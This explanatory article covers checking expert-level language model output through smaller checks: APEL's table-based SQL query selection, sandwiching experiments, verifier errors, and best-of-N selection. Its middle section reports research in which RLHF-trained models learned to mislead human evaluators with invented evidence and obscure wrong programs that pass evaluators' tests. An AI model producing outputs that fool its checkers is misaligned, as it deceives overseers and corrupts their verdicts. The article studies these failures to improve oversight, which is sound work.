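# Checking expert-level language model output through smaller, easier checks

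## The problem of checking work one could not do oneself

Decomposed validation is a way to check the output of a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) when the checker could not have written that output and cannot reliably judge it as a whole. It replaces one hard judgment with several easier ones and a rule for combining their results. Each easier judgment is called a *weak check* because it gives only partial evidence about whether the whole is right. Decomposed validation is part of a field called scalable oversight. Ruiqi Zhong, who worked in the field at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the AI company Anthropic, defines it as supervising AI systems on tasks where people struggle to work out the true answer on their own.

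Suppose that someone with a database of students and their pets wants the first names of the students who own both a cat and a dog. A language model offers two queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from a database. Both run to several lines, both join the same three tables, and both intersect something to do with cats with something to do with dogs. In outline they work as follows:

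- Query 1 lists the first names of the cat owners and the first names of the dog owners, and returns the names that appear on both lists.
- Query 2 lists the ID numbers of the cat owners and the ID numbers of the dog owners, keeps the numbers that appear on both lists, and returns the first names that go with them.

Query 1 is wrong. If Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, Query 1 returns "Alice" because the name is on both lists, although neither Alice has both pets. The two queries agree as long as no two students share a first name, so a casual trial run could easily miss the error. Zhong, Snell and colleagues use this pair to argue that even expert programmers find it hard to pick the right query by reading (*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, 2022). But someone who has never seen SQL can look at a table containing the two Alices and tell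 that nobody in it owns both animals.

The *validator* is the person or model that decides whether an output is acceptable, and the *proposer* is the model that produces the output or a list of candidate outputs. Passing Query 1 would be a *false acceptance*, and failing Query 2 would be a *false rejection*. A false rejection wastes good work, but a false acceptance is usually worse because the approved error goes into use and nobody has a reason to check it again.

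### How a validator's verdicts change what it sees

Developers use a validator's verdicts to shape a model's outputs as well as to sort finished ones, so the validator's error rate is not fixed. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method of training language models, people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers typically train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. This process rewards answers that seem right to the raters, whether or not they are right. *Scalable Oversight for Advanced AI System*, an undated set of teaching slides by Zhong, describes an AI research agent whose developers train it on reviewers' ratings of its papers. Better research would raise the ratings, but so would fancier plots, proofs that add nothing, lavish praise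 for the reviewers' own papers, and picking the settings that gave the best result without reporting the choice.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the same problem for an automatic validator that returns only pass or fail. They assume no false rejections, so every output is either correct, an accepted error or rejected. Write G, H and N for the probabilities that the model produces each kind. Training pushes up G + H, and nothing in that objective depends on how the total divides between correct outputs and errors. Whether the errors' share of accepted outputs, q, grows at a given moment depends on whether this quantity is positive:

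(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|²

Here g, h and n are the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs more likely, respectively. The first term is positive when moving away from rejected outputs and towards correct ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. When it is negative, it works against the errors. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so the push towards accepted errors is stronger when they already make up much of what passes. A blind spot in the validator therefore matters most where the proposer already makes that mistake fairly often.

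In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the effect of training depended on what share of accepted outputs were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, training improved correctness. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a validator that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong. After training, the validator accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. This extreme result came from a task built to be exploitable, in which the hint encouraged the error and 30% of the demonstrations the model had learned from contained it. The result shows that the pass rate can approach 100% while the work gets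 worse, but not how often this happens in practice.

The same paper proves that more verdicts from the same validator cannot expose the problem, because the record of prompts, outputs and verdicts would look the same whether all the accepted outputs were correct or some were wrong. Evidence about correctness from another source helps. When Moya and colleagues corrected the training with true labels for about a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. Weak checks are an attempt to get such evidence when nobody can supply true labels for whole outputs.

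Verdicts can also favour errors without any training. In *best-of-N selection* the proposer generates N outputs, the validator scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start from the observation that this succeeds only if the best-scoring correct output beats the best-scoring wrong one. Both maxima climb as N grows, and the more widely spread group climbs faster. Suppose that the scores of each group follow a bell curve, that correct outputs score higher on average by d, and that the standard deviation of the wrong outputs' scores is larger by s. Drawing more samples then helps at first and eventually hurts, with the wrong outputs catching up at roughly

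N* = exp(d² / 2s²)

If d is 1, the crossover comes at about 7 samples when s is 0.5 and at about 3,000 when s is 0.25. Yano and colleagues used several leading reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong responses were often more spread out, which is the pattern that can produce a crossover.

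The harm from selecting with a flawed validator seems to vary a good deal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance commonly rises and then falls as N, the number of samples, increases. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a perfect validator with flawed ones across 60 cases, using models that control robots. Going from 1 sample to 75 raised safe task completion from 43.8% to 49.8% with the perfect validator and to 47.0% with the flawed ones. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 4.5% with the perfect validator, but only to 9.1% with the flawed ones. Selection by a poor validator therefore still helped on average, though in one group of tasks safe completion dropped from 82% at 30 samples to 70% at 75. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reports that cheating on the tests was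 rare among language models acting in a software environment over many turns, and that no selection setting made it significantly more common. One plausible reason is that selection can only choose among things the proposer already does, while training changes what it does.

*Optimisation pressure* is the common name for training a model on a validator's verdicts or using those verdicts to select among many outputs. Either process makes the errors that the validator misses more common, so a validator with a low error rate on ordinary outputs may have a much higher one on the resulting outputs.

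### Zhong's proposal and the recipe behind it

Zhong (2025), in *Building Expert-Level Language Models from Decomposed Weak Validations*, a talk at Princeton University on 6 March 2025, generalized the response to this problem. He argued that if people's validation is fallible, models may learn to "hack" the validators and convince them of things that are wrong. He proposed breaking the hard judgment into weaker ones that are easier for people or models to make. People can validate a program by checking the values it returns, and a discovery about a dataset by checking it on individual samples. For example, nobody can read 10,000 customer reviews to confirm that complaints about delivery have become more common, but almost anyone can tell whether a single review complains about delivery.

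His teaching slides describe a method for this called "propose and reduce". A language model first proposes candidates. The method's designer then reduces the question of which candidate is correct to an easier one that a non-expert can answer, and chooses instances of the easier question whose answers are worth having.

The table used for a check should be small and should make the candidates disagree. For the request "How old is the youngest person from department A?", three equally likely candidates might return the lowest age in the whole company, the lowest age in department A, and the highest age in department A. On a table of two people, both in department A and aged 26 and 23, the candidates return 23, 23 and 26. A person who answers "23" rules out the third candidate but doesn't distinguish between the first two. Zhong puts the expected value of this question at 0.92 bits of information.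 If the table also includes a 19-year-old from department B, the candidates return 19, 23 and 26, so one answer separates all three (about 1.58 bits). A table of a thousand people might also separate them, but it would be too large for a person to find the right answer. Zhong considers the whole procedure successful if the candidate chosen after the easier checks is right more often than the proposer's own first choice.

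### What a method of this kind has to supply

Besides weak checks, a validation method needs a *combination rule*, a procedure that turns the results of the checks into a verdict on the whole output. It also needs a reason to think that an output that passes is correct.

In the weak check for the pet query, a person says what the correct answer would be on one small table. A Bayesian update then combines the answers. Each answer lowers the probability of the candidates that disagree with it but does not eliminate them, since the person may have made a mistake. Other methods average the results or require every check to pass. The choice of method affects which errors are more common, because requiring every check to pass reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

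The reason is the hardest part to supply. For the query, it is roughly that one of the candidates is correct, any two candidates that differ in meaning return different results on some table, and the procedure has found tables on which they do. Any of these claims can be false. If the proposer never wrote a correct query, the checks will pick out the least bad one. If no table contains two students with the same first name, Query 1 passes every time, however many tables the validator looks at. In that case the checks lack *coverage*, the share of possible faults in the whole that at least one weak check could expose.

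Having more people or models answer the same checks does not fix poor coverage, and it does little to reduce *correlated errors*, mistakes that several checks or validators make together. For example, five people who all misread "both cat and dog" as "either cat or dog" will outvote a sixth who reads it correctly. Breaking a judgment into smaller checks also raises the *decision load*, the number of separate verdicts a validator must give in one sitting or one model call. A validator with too many small decisions may do worse on each.

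### Testing a method when nobody knows the answer

Such a method is meant for tasks where the correct answers aren't available, so researchers test it on tasks where experts do know the answer and keep the experts out until the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls this design *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts use the model and the method under test to do the task as well as they can, without the experts' help, until they are satisfied with the result. The experts then score it. The method has helped if the non-experts do better with it than either they or the model do alone. Researchers can revise a method that falls short and test it again, aiming for one that works the first time on tasks for which no expert exists.

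Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which the method was just conversation with a chat model. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions, and from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was not enough to read the story. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of live experts.

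| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates, no five-minute limit) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Some participants began breaking questions into smaller ones on their own. On MMLU, they found it useful to ask the model about each answer option as a true-or-false question in a new conversation, and to ask for individual facts and definitions before asking the full question.

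The gains are large, but the setting was about as favourable as one could arrange. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no one could do in a real case, and left out two of the ten participants because they did better alone than the model did. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When the group vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Nobody trained the model on the participants' verdicts, so the experiment measures how well people can use an unreliable model, but not how they would fare against one under optimisation pressure. The same reservation applies to any sandwiching result in which the model stays fixed.

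The cases begin with people misled by a model trained on their approval. The next ones cover methods that check behaviour or samples, such as the results of a database query, a program's test cases or single items from a dataset. Later cases divide up the task, the long answer, the grading rubric or the question itself. Together, the cases help identify the conditions under which weak checks still work against a model trained to pass them.

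## People misled by a model trained on their approval

The digit-sequence experiment described above used an automatic validator with a deliberate blind spot. An earlier experiment used people as the validators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Zhong, the paper's second author, gave his talk on decomposed weak validations about six months later.

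### Tasks, evaluators and reward

The first task used QuALITY, the reading-comprehension collection from the sandwiching experiment. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and each test checks a program's output on one input against the correct output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

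The evaluators for the reading task were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They saw the question, the full passage and the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The evaluators for the programs were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python, the language of the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. After a trial round, the researchers dropped recruits who were careless or agreed blindly. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and did not tell them which version of the model had produced an output. Evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct from 0% to 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

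For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One predicted verdicts that people had given on similar answers and arguments. The other predicted the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' replies. No large collection of human verdicts on programs existed, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the initial model's attempts had passed most often.

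This substitute's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, only slightly below the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator and another. The verdicts' correlation with true correctness was 0.49, so two easy tests predicted people's approval better than correctness did.

### What changed after training

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on the task | Reading, reward from general chat preferences | Programming |
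|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| True correctness | little change | little change | little change |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance of wrong outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Wen and colleagues report only that correctness "barely increases". *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll discussed below, gives correctness as about 52% before training and 50% after for the reading task with the general reward. The programming model started at about 35%.

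The false acceptance rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from the model failing on different problems. On the reading task, after the model was trained with the first reward, evaluators did worse than a coin toss, which would give the wrong verdict half the time.

Wen and colleagues found no sign that evaluators tried less hard on the trained model's work. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the task and reward, so the result was not driven by a few gullible people. When the researchers trained versions of the models with true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and false acceptance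 rose much less. This suggests that the gap between the reward and the truth caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

On the reading task, the initial model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some started out supporting one option and ended up supporting the other, and some contained nonsensical or irrelevant invented evidence. After training, the model's invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case it made up a passage full of figures on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The arguments also supported the same option throughout, and their reasoning errors were subtler. Evaluators became more likely to say they were 100% confident in a wrong answer. On the programming task, most of the extra false acceptances came at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students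 knew how hard the problems were.

### Why the evaluators' own tests failed

The programming evaluators could write tests, which gave them a weak check on the programs. The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but those from the trained model could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen them.

In one problem, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles, each holding a 25, 50 or 100 ruble note, and the program has to determine whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The initial model's program looked up the notes of the previous two customers without checking that there were two. Evaluators spotted this easily because they often began by scanning for code that would fail on edge cases. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no obvious weakness, and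 it passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

Training also made wrong programs harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled branches. In another example, the initial model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the trained model's program only 32.6%. The evaluator rejected the better program because its clear structure exposed a missing condition. The evaluator could not follow the worse program and relied on three tests, which the program passed. So training made reading the code a weaker check and left evaluators more dependent on tests, which had also become less reliable.

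In a third case, a program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests but all four of the evaluator's, and the evaluator was certain that it was correct. If those four tests had been random draws from the APPS tests, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance (0.268⁴) of passing them all. The number of tests was therefore only part of the problem, because the evaluator's tests were also concentrated where the program worked. Wen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

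This is expected when people write tests under time pressure. To write a test, a person has to know the right output, which takes much longer to work out for three hundred numbers than for three small ones, so people with ten minutes choose the small input. The reward also favoured simple inputs by design, since it consisted of the two easiest tests. Training therefore rewarded programs for working on simple inputs but not for working on difficult ones. The evaluators and the reward tended to miss the same errors, and more tests of the same kind added little coverage.

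Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong output without relying on people's judgment. They used a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had built a probe that detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model they had deliberately trained to write them. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

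### Limits and criticism

The models had about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was small even in 2024. Evaluators only marked answers right or wrong, and Wen and colleagues did not test more or less skilled people. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, though the researchers point out that much of the feedback companies collect comes from anonymous users who may spend only about a minute on it. In the programming task, the reward came from a rule that imitated evaluators' habits, not from real verdicts on programs.

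Chandna and colleagues made the more serious criticism after examining the code. They found that during training on the reading task, the model was given only the beginning of each story, under 500 tokens (words or parts of words) out of thousands. They asked a stronger model, GPT-4o, whether the shortened stories contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that about 88% of the training examples did not. The reward models scored arguments using only the question and the two options, without any of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

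They then repeated the experiment with the general reward and a newer model that could process whole stories. Both the model and the reward model received the full text, the model reasoned before it answered, and the reward model had new instructions to check quotations. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In a further run, they kept the newer model and most of the other changes but hid most of the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, did not fall as the reward rose.

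In a reply published with the critique, the original authors defended the reward models' flaws as deliberate. They argued that real evaluators with little time cannot check a long article either, and that training software commonly shortens inputs. They described the experiment as a "model organism", meaning a model built to have a problem so that researchers can study it. But the 2024 paper had presented the training as standard practice and did not mention that the reward models did not receive the story. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, noted that later papers cite the experiment as an example of misalignment that arose naturally.

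The critique seriously weakens the reading half of the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. When neither the model nor the reward model has the information that makes an answer right, training can improve little besides persuasiveness. Even so, the persuasion worked on people who had the whole passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues also ran no human evaluation, so we don't know whether the roughly 28% of answers that were still wrong in their corrected version had become more convincing.

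The programming half of the experiment is more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit and were cut off at the end, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this half, but they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect.

Training on a faulty reward does not always make a model more misleading. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model wrongly agreed in 47.4% of cases before such training and 47.9% after. When training examples included a label for how strict the evaluator was, the rate fell to 21.6% on average, though the method worked in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three. The rate was lower when the label at test time described a stricter evaluator. These figures measure how often the model wrongly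 agreed, not whether people believed it.

Developers may also have trouble noticing bad human feedback. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted the preference labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the models' usual accuracy measure.

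### Evaluators who have already seen the answer

People can be bad at checking a model's answers even when nobody has trained the model on their judgments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time" and tested whether they could tell when it was wrong. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They scored 55% alone and 71% after talking with a chat model. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them.

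This result is less encouraging than the one from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants outperformed the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that on the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Participants could then outscore the model without any skill at spotting its errors, and their advantage would shrink as models became more knowledgeable. This explanation would not account for the gains on QuALITY, which tests understanding of a story.

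The second study gave people much more time. A group of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of smaller questions to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them verify its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who did the research without any AI also scored 73%.

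The lists were a simple form of decomposed validation, and one of them shows how it can go wrong. The question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in a single word, but two of the six suggested checks concerned phrases that appeared in both. A participant who confirmed those phrases would have learned that GPT-4 was right about them, but not which translation was better. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested checks across all the lists were likely to help a non-expert.

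After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 per correct answer in the study's second wave did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute this increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have become more confident in the conclusion each time they found support for any claim in the answer. The evidence is not conclusive, because this analysis was exploratory and participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

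If that explanation is right, when people learn the model's answer matters as much as how hard the check is. The freelancers knew GPT-4's conclusion before testing it, but someone looking at the table with the two Alices can work out which students own both animals before learning what either query returns.

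## Choosing a database query by looking at what it returns

The cat-and-dog example comes from APEL, a system by Zhong and colleagues that lets people who cannot program choose between programs. A person reads a request in English and a small table, then picks the output that answers the request. The outputs appear in random order and don't show which one the model ranks highest, so the model's conclusion cannot influence the person the way it may have influenced the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues.

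Zhong and colleagues wanted training data that paired English requests with correct SQL, which normally requires expensive experts. They adapted *programming by example*, in which a user supplies inputs and the outputs they should produce, and a computer searches for a program that fits. Good examples take time to write, and users may not think of the ones that matter. In APEL, the computer supplies the input and a choice of outputs, and the person only has to pick one. Pasupat and Liang had asked non-programmers similar questions in 2016, but for a simpler task with single tables, and they did not try to keep the tables easy to read.

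### From a request to a multiple-choice question

Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, proposed the queries. For each request, the researchers made 200 prompts containing sample requests and queries for the same database, and had Codex complete each prompt 20 times. They discarded queries that would not run, ran the rest on 1,000 random databases, and merged any that returned identical results on all of them, since a person who sees only outputs cannot tell such queries apart. The 16 most common groups became the candidates. Each group's share of the samples became its starting probability, or *prior*.

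The system next searches for a small database on which the candidates disagree and runs all of them on it. The person sees the request, the database and up to six different outputs, plus a "none of the above" option. Their choice raises the probability of the candidates that returned the chosen output and lowers that of the others. A person answers up to three questions about each request, but the questions stop early if one candidate's probability passes 0.9 or the search finds no useful database.

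For the request about students with both a cat and a dog, a two-row table, with one row for each Alice, is enough to tell the queries apart. Query 1 returns "Alice" and Query 2 returns nothing, so a person chooses between the queries by choosing the correct result. According to Zhong's slides, an expert wrote Query 1, so the table exposes an error that the expert missed.

### How an answer changes the probabilities

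Call a candidate query s, the database i, the query's output on it s(i), and the person's answer r. If p(s) is the candidate's probability before the answer, Bayes' rule gives its probability afterwards:

p(s | r) = p(s) · P(r | s(i)) / Σ p(s′) · P(r | s′(i))

The sum runs over all the candidates. The term P(r | s(i)) is the chance that the person would give answer r if s(i) were the correct output. During the study, Zhong and colleagues assumed that a person knows the answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an option at random.

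Suppose the request is "How old is the youngest person from department A?" and the table lists Alice, 26, and Bob, 23, from department A, and Cathy, 28, from department B. There are three candidate queries, their outputs are the only options, and Codex gives a wrong query a high probability. A person then picks the right output with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 and each wrong output with probability 0.1, so each correct answer multiplies the odds of the right query against either wrong one by 8. The accompanying table shows what happens if the person answers correctly each time and the three candidates return different outputs on every input table.

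| Candidate returns | Output on this table | Prior | After 1 answer | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest age in the company | 28 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Lowest age in department A (right) | 23 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Highest age in department A | 26 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |

One correct answer is enough to put the right query slightly ahead. The method can also recover from a mistake. If one of the three answers had favoured the highest age in the company, the right query would still have finished ahead, at 0.52.

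However, the rule treats each answer as independent evidence. Someone who misread "youngest" as "oldest" would choose the highest age in department A every time, and after three answers the wrong query would have a probability of 0.99. The rule cannot distinguish these answers from three careful ones, so it offers little protection against correlated errors.

### Finding a table worth asking about

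APEL measures how well a table separates the plausible candidates by its *expected information gain*, which is how much uncertainty the answer should remove on average:

IG(i) = H(p) − Σ P(r) · H(p after answer r)

The sum runs over the possible answers. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, equal to −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). P(r) is the probability of answer r, given the current beliefs about the candidates and the person's reliability. In the worked example, the first answer would provide about 1.16 bits if the person never made mistakes, but only about 0.46 bits if the person is right 80% of the time. This is one reason to keep the tables easy.

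Zhong and colleagues call their search "fuzz-then-drop". Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of random inputs. Their system generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain. It then removes a random 5% of the records. If the smaller database is less informative, it tries up to 20 removals and keeps the best. It continues until the database is small, then selects the most informative version with no more than 30 records. It repeats the procedure three times, breaks ties in favour of the smaller database, and deletes tables and columns that no candidate mentions. Finding a database can take several minutes, and the method is not guaranteed to find the best one.

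The first databases confused people. Some had random strings for names or put the United States in Asia, and some were so small that a query returned nothing. The researchers changed the search to copy values from a real sample database and to favor tables on which the candidate queries returned something. If a column in the sample database had no repeated values, the search also favored tables without repeats in that column, because non-programmers found it odd for two people with different IDs to share a name.

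That last preference makes tables easier to read but somewhat reduces coverage. The search drops it only when it cannot find an informative table with it. If the sample database had no repeated first names and the candidates also disagreed about something else, a person could answer all three questions without seeing two Alices.

A check is weak evidence for the right candidate if a wrong one would also pass it, as a smaller experiment shows. Zhong and colleagues applied APEL to regular expressions, patterns that accept some strings of text and reject others. GPT-4 proposed the candidates, and a simulated person answered without errors. GPT-4's first choice was right 64% of the time. When each question used a string that the leading candidate would accept, accuracy reached 68% after three questions. When each question instead used a string on which the candidates disagreed, accuracy reached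 77%, the highest possible because GPT-4 had not proposed a correct pattern for the rest. These strings were also shorter, averaging 5.3 characters compared with 11.6.

### What eleven non-programmers achieved

The human study used 240 requests from SPIDER, a public collection of English requests that database experts had paired with SQL queries. The participants were 11 university students with no computer science degree or SQL experience, who watched a 12-minute tutorial. On average, 2.5 students worked on each request, and each of them answered 1.84 questions about it. The databases averaged about 8 records. Students picked the right output 72% of the time.

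| Difficulty of request | Codex's first choice, % correct | Chosen through APEL, % correct | Original experts, % correct | A right query among the candidates, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78 | 83 | 93 | 91 |
| Medium | 65 | 80 | 78 | 91 |
| Hard | 43 | 73 | 63 | 92 |
| Extra hard | 36 | 47 | 50 | 69 |
| All | 59 | 75 | 75 | 88 |

The method succeeded by the standard in Zhong's slides because it raised accuracy from 59% to 75%. The gain was largest on hard requests, where Codex often included the right query in its list but ranked another first. On easy requests, the students still did clearly worse than the experts. The two groups tied overall, but this isn't quite a direct comparison because the students started from Codex's list of candidates and the experts had no such help.

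The way the answers were combined also improved accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues took one random student per request, eliminated every query inconsistent with that student's answers and kept the most probable of the rest, accuracy was 67%. The full method reached 75%. It combined all the students' answers and estimated how often each student made mistakes and how difficult each subject area was. It did this without an answer key by giving more weight to students who tended to agree with one another and with Codex. This is sensible when mistakes are unrelated, but it would also give more weight to students who shared a misunderstanding.

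To establish the correct answers, two of the researchers worked through the requests in APEL themselves, settled their disagreements and compared the results with the experts' queries. They corrected 61 of the 240 expert labels, which is why the experts score 75%. SPIDER's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. Many of the errors resemble the one about the two Alices, in that the query works until the data contain something slightly unusual:

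- For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert's query returned one name even when several people shared the lowest age.
- A list of singers with the number of concerts each had given left out the singers who had given none.
- A count of countries with a republican government missed those listed as a "Federal Republic".

The researchers kept the original label when a request was ambiguous, which gave the experts the benefit of the doubt. But the corrected labels came largely from APEL's own questions, so an error that none of its tables exposed could have stayed in the answer key. The interface also gave the students some feedback that would not exist in real use. When a student's last answer disagreed with SPIDER's query, it sometimes prompted them to explain why they had not chosen that query's output.

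In a separate simulation, an imaginary person always picked the output of SPIDER's query. Accuracy rose from 72% for Codex's first choice to 91%, close to the 94% of requests that had a right candidate. With only one question per request, accuracy was 81%. A single question about SPIDER's own sample databases gave 86%, but those databases averaged more than 33,000 records, far too many for a person to read. APEL's databases contained about 10 records in total for each request.

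Codex scores 72% in the simulation and 59% in the human study, partly because the simulation treated the original expert labels as correct. Codex's prompts contained examples by the same experts, so it may have copied some of their habitual errors. The simulation would score such an error as correct whenever the label contained it too.

All these accuracies are now out of date. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best systems scored 86.6% on SPIDER by 2025, although such scores depend on the quality of SPIDER's labels. The more durable finding is that people who could not read the programs, and were wrong more than a quarter of the time, could still improve on the model's ranking.

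### What the tables missed

APEL fell 25 percentage points short of perfect accuracy, and 12 of those points were lost because Codex sometimes proposed no correct query. A "none of the above" option lets a person report this problem but does not produce a better query.

Sometimes no query could be right. One database listed each orchestra's founding year and recording company, and the request was "Which recording company was founded the earliest?" The data did not contain the answer. SPIDER's query returned the company that recorded the oldest orchestra, and APEL had no option for "not enough information". A student pointed this out in a comment, but the system did not use comments.

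Other requests were ambiguous. One asked for a count of Kyle's friends in a table with two Kyles, and some students spent a long time guessing what it meant. A few questions required tedious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456, because the search measured difficulty only by the number of records. Some students found the work boring and said they would not do it again.

The limit of 30 records makes some faults impossible to detect. For example, if a user requests departments with more than 40 employees, a candidate query might wrongly include departments with exactly 40. No permitted database has enough records to distinguish that query from the correct one. APEL also compares queries only by what they return, so someone would have to judge their efficiency and readability in another way.

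Two queries that mean different things can return the same result on existing data. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) tested pairs of queries that represented competing readings of the same request, swapping two values in one column and running both queries again. Of 1,206 pairs, 424 returned the same result before the swap and different results after it. A system that merged queries whenever they agreed on the current data would have lost a real distinction in those 424 cases. APEL's merging step is safer because it uses 1,000 databases, but it still tests only a sample of possible databases.

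Liang and colleagues point to newer tools that search more systematically than fuzzing. VeriEQL, for example, checks whether two queries agree on every permitted database up to a certain size. SpotIt+ looks for a database that satisfies constraints learned from real data and on which two queries return different results. Learned constraints may not help if the real data are faulty, though. APEL could distinguish a query that sorts people by birthday from one that sorts them by age, using a confusing table in which ages did not match birthdays, but SPIDER's sample database already contained such records.

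### Asking what the user meant

Showing the user a table may be an indirect way to clarify an ambiguous request. Qiu and colleagues keep APEL's criterion, expected information gain, but ask about the request in words. For "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", they give four candidate queries with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, for a total uncertainty of 1.92 bits. A question that separates only the fourth candidate, which also includes the marketing department, has an expected gain of 0.72 bits. A question about the date would have an expected gain of about 0.97 bits, because it splits the probability more evenly, 0.6 to 0.4.

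Such questions are quick to answer, but they test less because they establish what the user wants without showing whether the query returns it. The user can also resolve only the differences that the system can describe. Some questions may be pointless because the queries do the same thing. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) criticises a method based on the information gain of individual clauses for ignoring this. For example, one query listed by Qiu and colleagues selects people who joined after 31 December 2020, and another selects people who joined on or after 1 January 2021. If the column contains dates without times, both conditions select the same people, so asking about the difference would waste the user's time.

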